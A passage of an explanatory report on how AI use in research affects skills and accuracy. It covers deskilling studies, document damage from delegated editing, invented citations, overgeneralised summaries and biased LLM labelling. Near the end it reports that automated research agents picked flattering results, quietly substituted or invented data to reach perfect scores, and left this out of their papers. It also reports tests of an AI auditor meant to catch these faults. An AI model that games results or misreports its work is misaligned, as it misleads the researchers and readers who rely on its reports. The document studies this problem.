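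The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. A researcher could similarly notice an odd result without knowing which other figures to compare it with.

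The kind of skill seems to matter as well as the amount of practice. Navigation suffered more than hand-flying, even though the pilots rarely practised either without automation. In a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe, pilots who had not flown for four months kept their hand-eye skills but got significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight. Apart from some laboratory work, most research skills are closer to navigation than to hand-flying.

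Casner and colleagues think that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation does. About every two minutes, they asked pilots in a simulator whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots who reported more wandering thoughts made more navigation errors (r = .56). If the explanation is right, two pilots who hand over the same work could keep different amounts of skill. But the pilots whose minds wandered may have made more errors because they were distracted at the time, not because they had lost skill.

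The study also had no earlier test of the same pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it shows which skills were weak but not how far they had declined. Its encouraging result on hand-flying applies only to people who first learned the skill well. Casner and colleagues warn that the result may not hold for future pilots if their training includes less hand-flying.

### An aid that only highlights

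In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspect tissue on the screen, but the doctor still steers the camera, sees the whole image and decides what to remove. The AI therefore works only at the information stages and at a fairly low level, like a grammar checker that underlines a doubtful word. This kind of automation should be among the least likely to erode skills.

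Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found signs that using AI may weaken doctors' skill when they work without it. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and used it on some days but not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors who performed them had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

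The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after (p = .009). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

This was a before-and-after comparison, not a randomised trial, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, and the doctors may have been busier. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference between the two periods.

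Detection rates fell most at the centres where they were highest at the start. This could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is often followed by more ordinary ones.

The later detection rate on days *with* AI is also hard to interpret. It was 25.3%, below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not significant. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, so even a useful aid could not bring the rate back up. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that earlier randomised trials exaggerated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in those trials had already become worse at working without it.

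Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any ability. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did about half of their colonoscopies without AI, so three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a reminder to search carefully might do more good than retraining. Levartovsky and Kopylov's letter about the study cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved over less of the image when they had AI.

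In another letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". A doctor who can rely on AI to point out growths may spend more effort exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. However, Budzyń and colleagues didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else. In their reply to the letters, they say the study was designed to generate hypotheses and the field needs trials to find out whether the effect is real.

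*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a Japanese study by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, found no such decline. It followed colonoscopies at one hospital from 2021 to 2023, with AI in half of the rooms, and compared 4,712 patients, matched so that those examined with and without AI were similar. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the hospital introduced AI kept improving even in rooms without it, and the other doctors showed no significant change in those rooms. This study was also observational, and a single hospital may have unusual training or staff.

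Both studies involved AI that helps doctors detect adenomas, and in both, doctors did about half of the colonoscopies without it. The amount of work doctors handed over is therefore unlikely to explain the different results. The Polish result is a good reason to test whether low-level aids affect skill, but it isn't strong enough to show that they do.

### Learning with AI

Experienced doctors and pilots have skills to lose. A beginner may instead fail to acquire a skill because AI does the part of the work that would have taught it. The same can happen to an experienced person who is learning something new.

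*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. None had used Trio, a code library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had 35 minutes to complete two tasks with it. Half had access to a chatbot that could write the full, correct code for both. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI.

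In an early pilot study, 35% of the no-AI group used AI anyway. The researchers later switched to a different recruitment platform and checked recordings of participants' screens.

The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which may be how they learned to do it. This is probably the worst skill to lack when supervising AI-written code, because it directly affects *m*, the chance of missing an error.

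Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways in which people used the chatbot:

| What people did | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the chatbot write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
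| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

People who handed over more work didn't consistently score lower. Those who had the chatbot write the code and then asked about it handed over nearly as much as those who only pasted the code in, but scored more than twice as high. The lowest scores came from people who had the chatbot fix or check their code, which an AI policy could easily treat as a smaller use than having it write everything.

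These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the chatbot. The two who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or better programmers, and might have scored well without AI. To find out whether the questions helped, researchers would have to tell some people to ask them and others not to. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what people remembered a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than chatbots do, because people have to think through fewer requests, but they did not test this.

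An experiment at a high school in Turkey did assign students to different versions of an AI tool. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that nearly 1,000 students took part in autumn 2023, practising mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. One group had only textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which had safeguards such as giving hints instead of answers.

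When the AI was no longer available, students who had practised with GPT Base, a plain chatbot, got grades 17% lower than students who had never had it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to students using the chatbot as a "crutch". The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely prevented this harm. A policy that recorded only "used a chatbot for practice problems" would put GPT Base and GPT Tutor users in the same tier.

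Learning seems to depend on which part of the work people hand over, and whether they go back to it, rather than on how much they hand over. This experiment could still be read as support for the idea that handing over more work does more harm, because GPT Tutor's hints left students to solve the problem and so automated less than full answers did. But a student who asks a model to format her references probably learns as much statistics as before. If she asks it for one line of advice on which test to use, she may skip the only part of the analysis that would have taught her anything.

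*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Walker, Fesler and colleagues, 2026), a review from Stanford, covers a wider range of experiments. Out of 1,686 papers, it identifies 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect. Although the review is for schools, most of the new studies took place in colleges and universities. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for *Education Week* in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

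AI appears to help learning more when students use it to understand material than when they use it to produce work, although neither use helps consistently. For example, Brazilian undergraduates who used AI finished a presentation faster but did worse on a surprise test of the concepts. In Canada, beginners who had AI write complete programs did well on the task but showed little understanding of the solution. But some American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on later tests without AI. In one of these studies, the students who learned most were better at writing prompts and at filtering and verifying the answers.

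The review has no evidence on long-term effects. In the few studies where learning gains persisted, the follow-up tests came three days to a week later. Students often reported a better experience with AI when they had learned no more than others, so their impressions are a poor measure of learning.

More optimistic summaries of this research deserve some suspicion. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit of 39 statistical reviews of AI in education. All of the reviews found benefits, but the audit found serious flaws in them that peer reviewers had missed.

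### Losses that nobody notices

The students in these experiments took a test soon after using AI. At work, people may hand a task to AI for years without anyone finding out whether they can still do it themselves.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) is a case study of a firm whose accountants relied on software to manage fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. Managers decided to stop using the software, although it seemed to work well. The accountants then struggled to do the work themselves, which caused significant disruption for clients, according to UQ SchoolsNet's *AI and skillsets* (2024). An earlier paper on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2018), describes the loss of skill as latent because it became apparent only when the software was gone.

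They explain the loss as a vicious circle. As people rely more on the software, they pay less attention to what it is doing, to whether its output is right and to keeping up their own skills. Their skills then erode, so they have more reason to rely on the software. The organisation becomes complacent too, and workers and their managers may not notice the loss.

This evidence comes from one firm, and nobody had tested the accountants before they started using the software. Missing records or procedures may have caused some of the trouble. Some of the accountants may also never have learned to do the work by hand, rather than having lost the skill.

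An organisation can lose a skill without any of its members losing it. For example, a laboratory might have five analysts who can all check a statistical model by hand. If one of them leaves each year and is replaced by someone who has only done such analyses with AI, after five years nobody in the laboratory will be able to check a model by hand, although no analyst has become less skilled.

New staff may also have fewer chances to learn from their colleagues. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), an interview study of junior software developers, 12 of 13 accounts were of developers who no longer asked colleagues about syntax, choosing a library or implementing a feature, because AI now answers those questions. They still asked senior colleagues about project conventions, business rules and overall design. Most of them thought that learning through AI was shallower. These are impressions,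 not test results, but if juniors stop asking basic questions, seniors have fewer chances to notice what the juniors don't understand.

Penttinen argues in *Technology-induced erosion of skills* that people have to let go of obsolete skills to benefit from automation, and that losing skills becomes a problem when people remain accountable for work they no longer understand well enough. Researchers are in that position whenever they use AI for something beyond their own expertise, because publishers hold them responsible for the whole paper, whatever the tier of AI use.

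### Which research skills have researchers tested?

Several of these studies measured skills that scientists use, but mostly in people who were still learning them:

| Skill | People tested | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and debugging code that uses a new library | Programmers | Worse on the same day among those who had used AI |
| Solving mathematics problems | High-school students | Worse after a plain chatbot, with little harm after one with safeguards |
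| Writing an essay | College students who had mainly used AI for drafting | Better essays with AI, but the gain disappeared |
| Understanding new material | Students in many studies | Mixed |
| Finding abnormalities in images | Experienced doctors | Worse in Poland, no decline in Japan |

The essay result comes from an exploratory analysis that Walker and colleagues describe. It shows that the students gained nothing lasting from AI, not that they became worse writers. Shen and Tamkin cite a similar finding about data science. Consultants without technical training could do more with AI, but lost the extra ability once they no longer had access to it. They had never learned the skill, so this isn't skill decay either.

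None of these studies tested whether experienced researchers get worse at analysing data, searching the literature, judging a paper or thinking of good questions after having a model do it for years. So far there is concern about these skills but no evidence of decline. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field up to June 2026, lists human expertise among the open challenges for AI-assisted research. The concern is reasonable because these are mental skills, like the ones the pilots had trouble with, but we can't use pilots' navigation errors to estimate how fast a statistician would lose skill.

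The effect on skill is also untested for copyediting, the use that most policies treat as safest. The lowest tier would include both an experienced author who lets a tool correct her commas and a doctoral student who is still learning to write scientific English. The experienced author probably loses little skill that matters. The student may learn a lot from the tool if he reads each marked change and works out the reason for it, but if he accepts every change unread, he may never learn to notice when a correction has altered his meaning.

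## What goes wrong when AI edits, searches or summarises?

Most policies treat copyediting, literature search and summaries as light uses of AI, and several exempt polishing from disclosure. How much can go wrong depends partly on what the author asks for, because "editing" can mean anything from a single grammar check to months of revision that a model does largely alone.

### Twenty edits to one document

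*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) examines the heavier kind of editing by measuring how much of a document survives when someone gives a model one editing job after another and checks nothing in between. The three Microsoft researchers built DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 professional fields, from accounting to crystallography, and ran 19 models on it.

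Measuring the damage from AI edits would normally require a correct version of every edited document. Laban and colleagues avoided this requirement by using edits that a model can undo. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a fresh session, it merges the files back into one, in date order. A perfect model would return the original accounts, so any difference is damage. Each test chains ten of these round trips, or 20 edits.

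A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 grams lowers the score, but rewriting the 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms does not.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large loss by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
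| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |

The three best models in the test damaged an average of 25% of the content by the end, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. Models did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91 on documents of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) but only 60 on documents of 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper.

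About 80% of the damage came from large losses, meaning drops of at least ten points in a single round trip. Most round trips with the best models went well, so a user who checked a few might reasonably conclude that the model was safe. Weaker models mainly deleted content, whereas the best ones mainly altered it. An accountant may notice a missing page of expenses but overlook a wrong amount in the right column, because it looks like any other amount.

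Models did best on Python code, where 17 of the 19 preserved the content almost perfectly, and worse on recipes and fiction. Research policies tend to call for more scrutiny of scripts than of prose, even though the models preserved code better. Scripts still need scrutiny, because a model can choose the wrong statistical test for a program and then preserve that program perfectly.

Microsoft's later *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test with little human checking, which doesn't measure a model's overall ability, whether it completes tasks or whether users are satisfied. Commercial systems can also reduce the damage by verifying each step and using tools made for the field. When Laban and colleagues gave four models simple tools for handling files and running code, the models' scores fell by another six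 points on average, but such a basic set-up is weak evidence of how a well-built product would perform.

The scores are also from models that were current in April 2026. OpenAI's models went from 14.7 to 71.5 in 16 months, so newer ones probably lose less. But *DocOps* (2026), a July benchmark of 210 document tasks, still found that agents did substantially worse when a task was longer or required them to preserve more of the document's structure. *WordEval* (2026), from November, tests edits to Word files and catches failures that don't show in the text or in a screenshot, such as a heading that looks right but has lost the style that puts it in the table of contents.

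None of these results gives an error rate for a grammar check. The edits in DELEGATE-52 were deliberately difficult, and tasks that reorganised a whole document did more damage than local changes. An author who asks a model once to correct her commas runs much less risk than one who has it restructure her paper after each round of co-author comments, though both might say they had help with the writing.

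### When a polish changes the claim

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing a single polish. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after an expert commented on each draft. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments, with instructions that ranged from improving the essay generally to correcting only its grammar. They then converted every version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how far each revision had moved from the draft.

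The models changed the essays more than the students did, and mostly in the same direction. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars, "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". A model told to edit the grammar changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion. A careful reader might notice that the reason no longer supports the conclusion, but only someone with the original draft could tell whether the reason or the conclusion was wrong.

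It is hard to say how often polishing does this. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models frequently changed a student's conclusion even when told to correct only the grammar or make minimal edits. But their measure also registers harmless rewording, so the distances are not error rates. The models also received the expert's comments, some of which concerned claims and evidence, and a comment such as "strengthen this argument" conflicts with an instruction to correct only the grammar. The comments don't seem to explain the changes, though. According to the researchers, the comments helped to limit the models' changes, and the essays' emotional tone changed even more without them.

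When the researchers asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and added many adjectives. These cuts can matter in a scientific paper, where phrases such as "we suspect" and "in our sample" often limit a claim.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, with 55 randomly assigned access to a chatbot. Among those who had it write much of the text, the share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher than among people without AI. Those who used it only for information or advice wrote essays much like the ones people wrote alone. But people chose how heavily to use the chatbot, and someone with no strong view may be more willing to let it write the essay. The heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. An author who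 judges a draft by whether she is happy with it might not notice that it has become vaguer.

Readable text may also get less editing. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that paid researchers to edit abstracts for an imaginary conference. Those who didn't know where an abstract came from made fewer changes if AI had written it, often because they found it more readable. The difference largely disappeared when they knew the source. The trial measured how much people edited, not whether they caught mistakes, but it adds some direct evidence to the suspicion that fluent writing discourages checking.

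### Assistants that change the writer's mind

The essays in the happiness trial show what people wrote, which may differ from what they thought. Jakesch and colleagues (2023) measured both in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to suggest arguments for one side. These people were more likely to argue for that side in their posts, and their answers to a survey afterwards also shifted towards it.

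The researchers deliberately biased this assistant, and it suggested new sentences while people were still working out what to say. A tool that corrects a finished paragraph has less chance to influence its author. The researchers also surveyed people right after they wrote, so the shift may have faded within days.

If an ordinary assistant did have this effect, the author would find it hard to notice. She normally checks a polished sentence against what she believes, so if the assistant has changed her belief, the sentence will seem right to her. A co-author who remembers the earlier discussion might notice the change, or the author might if she had spent five minutes writing down her conclusion before opening the tool.

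### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references are easier to count, since a paper either exists or doesn't. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, searched for them in 17,842 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. They found 20 papers with at least one invented reference in 2024 and 275 in 2025. At EMNLP 2025, the last of the conferences, 3.7% of papers had at least one. Authors did this even though ACL's policy already told them to cite accurately when they used AI to search the literature.

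The true figure is probably higher, because Sakai and colleagues focused on references that mentioned certain venues and gave authors the benefit of the doubt. They also warn that an author may have copied an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using AI.

Two much larger audits found that the problem is growing, but their estimates of its size differ widely. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. Some references always fail to match a database because of typing errors or obscure sources, so the researchers treated the failure rate before ChatGPT as normal and counted the excess since then as invented. By August 2025,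 the excess was between 0.21% and 1.91% of references, depending on the collection. They estimated 146,932 invented references for all of 2025.

The other audit, by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, covered nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives the share of papers with at least one invented reference:

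| Period | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The audit found 4,046 invented references in all, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). Zhao and colleagues estimated about twice as many for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Their rate for that archive was 0.27%, which at about 51 references per paper means about one invented reference for every seven papers.

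Differences in method probably explain much of this gap. Topaz and colleagues looked for individual fabrications and used AI to set aside formatting differences, so they may have missed many fabrications. Zhao and colleagues did not classify individual references as invented, so anything else that has made references harder to match since 2022 would inflate their estimate. They still regard the estimate as conservative. The safest conclusion is that the rate rose steeply up to early 2026, but that nobody knows it to within a factor of ten.

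It may have fallen since, because newer tools can look papers up as they write. In late November, Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline that invented references "may be a thing of the past", but a headline doesn't measure how common they are.

### How they got through

An author who gets ten references from a model may recognise eight and assume the other two are fine. Most affected papers contain only one or two invented references among dozens of real ones, which fits this explanation better than the idea that a few people are publishing wholly fake papers. Experienced authors seem less prone to the problem. In the arXiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues examined, senior authors on affected papers had previously published 62% fewer papers than senior authors on similar papers without invented references. Larger teams also had fewer invented references, perhaps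 because somebody on the team knew the literature.

Reviewers rarely know every paper in a reference list, and Sakai and colleagues point out that conferences now give them many papers on unfamiliar subjects and little time to review them. Editors and moderators also miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions got past its moderators, whose job doesn't include auditing references. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there after peer review and editing. Better journals weren't much more likely to remove them, except for those at the very top.

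Anyone can look up a reference in about a minute. Software is faster but produces false alarms. Sakai and colleagues flagged titles that matched nothing in their databases, and found an invented reference in only 5% of papers with a single flag, compared with 77% of papers with four or more. The false alarms were mostly due to parsing errors and similar problems. A conference could check every paper by machine and ask a person to look at those with the most flags, although this would miss many papers with only one or two invented references.

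Another approach is to ask several models for references and keep only those they agree on. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested this on 69,557 references from ten models, and accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same reference. But papers that three models all name are likely to be well known, and a researcher searching the literature often needs ones she hasn't heard of.

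### Summaries that claim too much

A real reference can also fail to support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues think this is more common than an invented reference and much harder to detect, because someone has to read the cited paper. AI summaries are one possible cause.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested ten models in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. They compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original abstracts and articles and looked for conclusions that were broader than the source. A summary can overgeneralise in several ways:

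- It drops the limits on who was studied, so that "some patients in this trial improved" becomes "patients improve".
- It moves a result from the past tense to the present, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduces pain".
- It turns a finding into advice, so that "the drug reduced pain" becomes "doctors should prescribe the drug".

Three of the models, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. Telling the models to be accurate seems to have made the problem worse.

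These models are old by now, but the newer models in the test tended to do worse than the earlier ones. A broader conclusion, such as "The drug reduces pain", may still be true, and human authors write this way too, sometimes in the abstracts of their own papers. So the percentages measure how often a summary went beyond its source, and the share that would mislead a reader is probably smaller.

An overgeneralised sentence in a summary is hard to spot because nothing in it looks wrong. A researcher who knows the field may remember, for example, that a trial included only men under 40, but anyone else has to open the paper to find out. If that takes ten minutes, checking 15 summaries takes two and a half hours, which is much of the time the tool was supposed to save. Links to the source sentences shorten the check only if those sentences include the study's limits.

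### Are these errors small enough to ignore?

Editors could reasonably answer that most of these errors do little harm. An invented reference to a background fact doesn't change a paper's result, and the journal can correct it. An author can undo an edit. The four checks also differ a great deal in price:

| Error | Known rate | Who could catch it | What a check takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from delegated editing | About 25% of content after 20 hard edits, for the best models of April 2026 | Anyone with the previous version | A comparison after every edit |
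| Changed meaning after a polish | Unknown, but frequent in one study of student essays | Mainly the author | Reading each change beside the draft |
| Invented reference | Between 0.21% and 1.91% of references in August 2025, by the higher estimate | Anyone | About a minute, or software |
| Overgeneralised summary | 26% to 73% of cases for three older models | Someone who reads the source | Minutes or more per paper |

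The editors' answer is partly right for references. Checking every one by hand would take more time than it saved. At a rate of 0.27%, a person would have to look up about 370 references to find one that is invented. At a minute each, that is six hours of work to prevent an error that might waste a quarter of an hour of a reader's time.

But the rate is much higher among references that come straight from a model. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which between 19.9% and 91.4% of such references were invented. Even at the lowest rate, an author who looked up the references a model gave her would find about one invented reference in every five, after five minutes' work. She also knows which references came from a model, which a reviewer usually doesn't.

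Correcting an error also depends on someone noticing it. Invented references have started to appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them, so a quick search may now seem to confirm that they exist. When somebody notices an error, the work of correcting it often falls on people who didn't make it. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) describes how the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to researchers, including Sarah Richardson, to tell them about false citations of their work.

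The consequences for an author can be far out of proportion to the harm. In *人工智能虚构史料、伪造文献频现，多家期刊声明抵制* ("AI invents historical sources and fakes references, and journals object"), Yue (2026) reports that the Chinese journal *Science Technology and Engineering* will retract published papers with fabricated references and ban all their authors for three to five years, or for life.

The argument that small errors matter little is weakest when the errors all lean the same way. Suppose 15 summaries each misstate how well a drug works by about one percentage point. If the errors are random, some will be too high and others too low, and the average of the 15 will typically be off by only about a quarter of a point (1/√15). If every summary exaggerates by one point, the average will too, however many summaries the researcher reads.

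Several of the errors seem to be biased in a consistent direction. Summaries make findings broader, and polishing moved the student essays in a common direction. When invented references name real people, they tend to name prominent researchers, with 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. An editor who looks at one paper at a time would be unlikely to notice these patterns, because they would see only a slightly confident sentence or a plausible name.

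## What goes wrong when AI analyses data or runs a whole study?

AI errors in preparing or analysing data can change a study's result, whereas errors in references or in polishing sentences usually do not.

Labelling is a common example. A political scientist who wants to know whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones first needs thousands of sentences labelled as left-wing or right-wing. Researchers used to hire students or experts for this, but many now use a language model. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, reviewed 93 papers about the practice. Of these, 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions, but 48 of those 85 ignored the need to validate the model. Springer Nature's lowest level of risk includes data cleaning, so a researcher could easily assume that labelling belongs there too.

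### Labels that change the conclusion

Baumann and colleagues also tested whether a model's labels lead to the same conclusions as human labels. They had 18 models label the texts from 37 labelling tasks in published social science, with at least five prompts for each task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, like the one about manifestos, with the human labels and with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

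| Source of the labels | False differences | Missed differences | Reversed differences | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. For GPT-4o it is (26.3 + 31.7 + 4.3)/2, or about 31%.

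The smallest model was hardly better than random labels. More surprisingly, GPT-4o produced false differences three times as often as random labels did. Random mistakes fall equally on both parties' manifestos, so they tend to hide differences, whereas a model's mistakes may fall mostly on one party's and create a false difference. Suppose 30% of the sentences in each party's manifestos are right-wing, but the model labels some neutral sentences about tax right-wing, and the Conservatives write about tax more. It might then label 33% of the Conservatives' sentences right-wing and 30% of Labour's. With 100 sentences from each party, that gap would not be statistically significant, because its standard error is about 6.6 points. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls to about 0.66 points, and the false gap is highly significant.

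Checking a sample of the labels doesn't reliably catch this. In one task, some models scored 93% on a standard measure of labelling accuracy and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A researcher who checked 100 of those labels would find only a few mistakes and might reasonably decide the model was good enough.

Larger models made fewer errors, but with diminishing returns. The error rate was 50.3% for the Llama model with one billion parameters, 36.6% for the one with eight billion and 31.6% for the one with 70 billion. The task often affected the error rate more than the choice of model did, with rates ranging from 5% for detecting humour to more than 65% for some models on political ideology.

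How detailed a prompt was and whether it included examples seemed to matter very little, accounting for less than 1% of the variation in errors that Baumann and colleagues could explain. But they could explain only about 15% of the variation, and a prompt style that makes no difference on average can still change an individual result. By choosing among the study's models and prompts, a dishonest researcher could have produced a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was none, and reversed 68.3% of the real differences. An honest researcher who tries several prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking results may do a milder version of this without realising it.

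### What human labels corrected

With only 100 human labels and no model, the rate of false differences was about 10%. Adding the model's labels for all the other texts raised it to 30–40%, because the few correct labels could not outweigh the many biased ones.

Statistical methods can use the human labels to estimate and correct the model's bias. The better ones cut the rate of false differences to about the usual 5%, but raised the share of real differences missed by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall error was about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model. The remaining errors presumably came from the smaller sample, since the study treated the human labels as correct.

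The 31% figure includes cases where a difference just reaches significance with human labels (p = .04) and just misses it with a model's (p = .06), which count as wrong conclusions although the two results are almost the same. Errors were most common near the significance threshold, but they remained substantial far from it, and a reversed difference is a serious mistake at any p-value. The models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

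This makes labelling a bad fit for tiers based on how much of the work AI does. The political scientist in the example chose the question, the statistical test and the interpretation, and never gave the model the hypothesis, but the model's labels could still have determined the answer.

### Faults that the paper leaves out

An agent that runs a whole study makes many such choices and may not mention them in the paper. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that do this for machine learning, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes, so that neither system could have seen the answers online, and set traps for four faults:

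| Possible fault | The trap | What the systems did |
|---|---|---|
| Picking easy datasets | A choice of 20 datasets, with the best earlier score on each | The AI Scientist favoured easy ones, and Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four on the list |
| Data leakage, or using the test answers during development | Wrong answers in the test data, which limited the score that an honest method could get | Neither used the test answers, but some runs beat the limit in another way |
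| Picking a flattering measure | Two equally good measures that gave different scores | Neither picked the flattering one on purpose, but the order of the list affected the choice |
| Choosing results after the fact | Test scores swapped between five experiments | Both leaned towards the experiments with high test scores |

The data leakage test revealed a problem it was not designed to detect. In three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported a perfect score where a legitimate method should have scored no more than 70% or 80%. It had used only part of the data or made up a new dataset. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs. The finished papers sometimes did not mention the change, so readers would have seen only an excellent score.

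Luo and colleagues tested more directly whether the systems choose results after the fact. Developers are supposed to pick a method by how well it does on training and validation data, then use the test data once, at the end. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments and swapped the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. The AI Scientist never picked the experiment ranked lowest on training and validation before the swap, but picked it 49% of the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory's rate rose from 1% to 10%.

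This exaggerates a result more when there is less test data. Suppose five methods all have a true accuracy of 70%, and a system tests each on a different set of 100 examples. Chance typically moves a score by about 4.6 points, so the best of the five scores will average about 75%. With 10,000 examples for each method, the best score would average only about half a point too high. Results from a small medical dataset are therefore much more vulnerable than results from a large collection of images.

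### Reading the paper or reading the logs

Luo and colleagues also measured how well an AI auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it. The auditor saw either the paper alone or the paper with the code and the logs of each step the system took.

| What the auditor saw | Accuracy | Faulty projects it flagged | Sound projects it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
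| Paper | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
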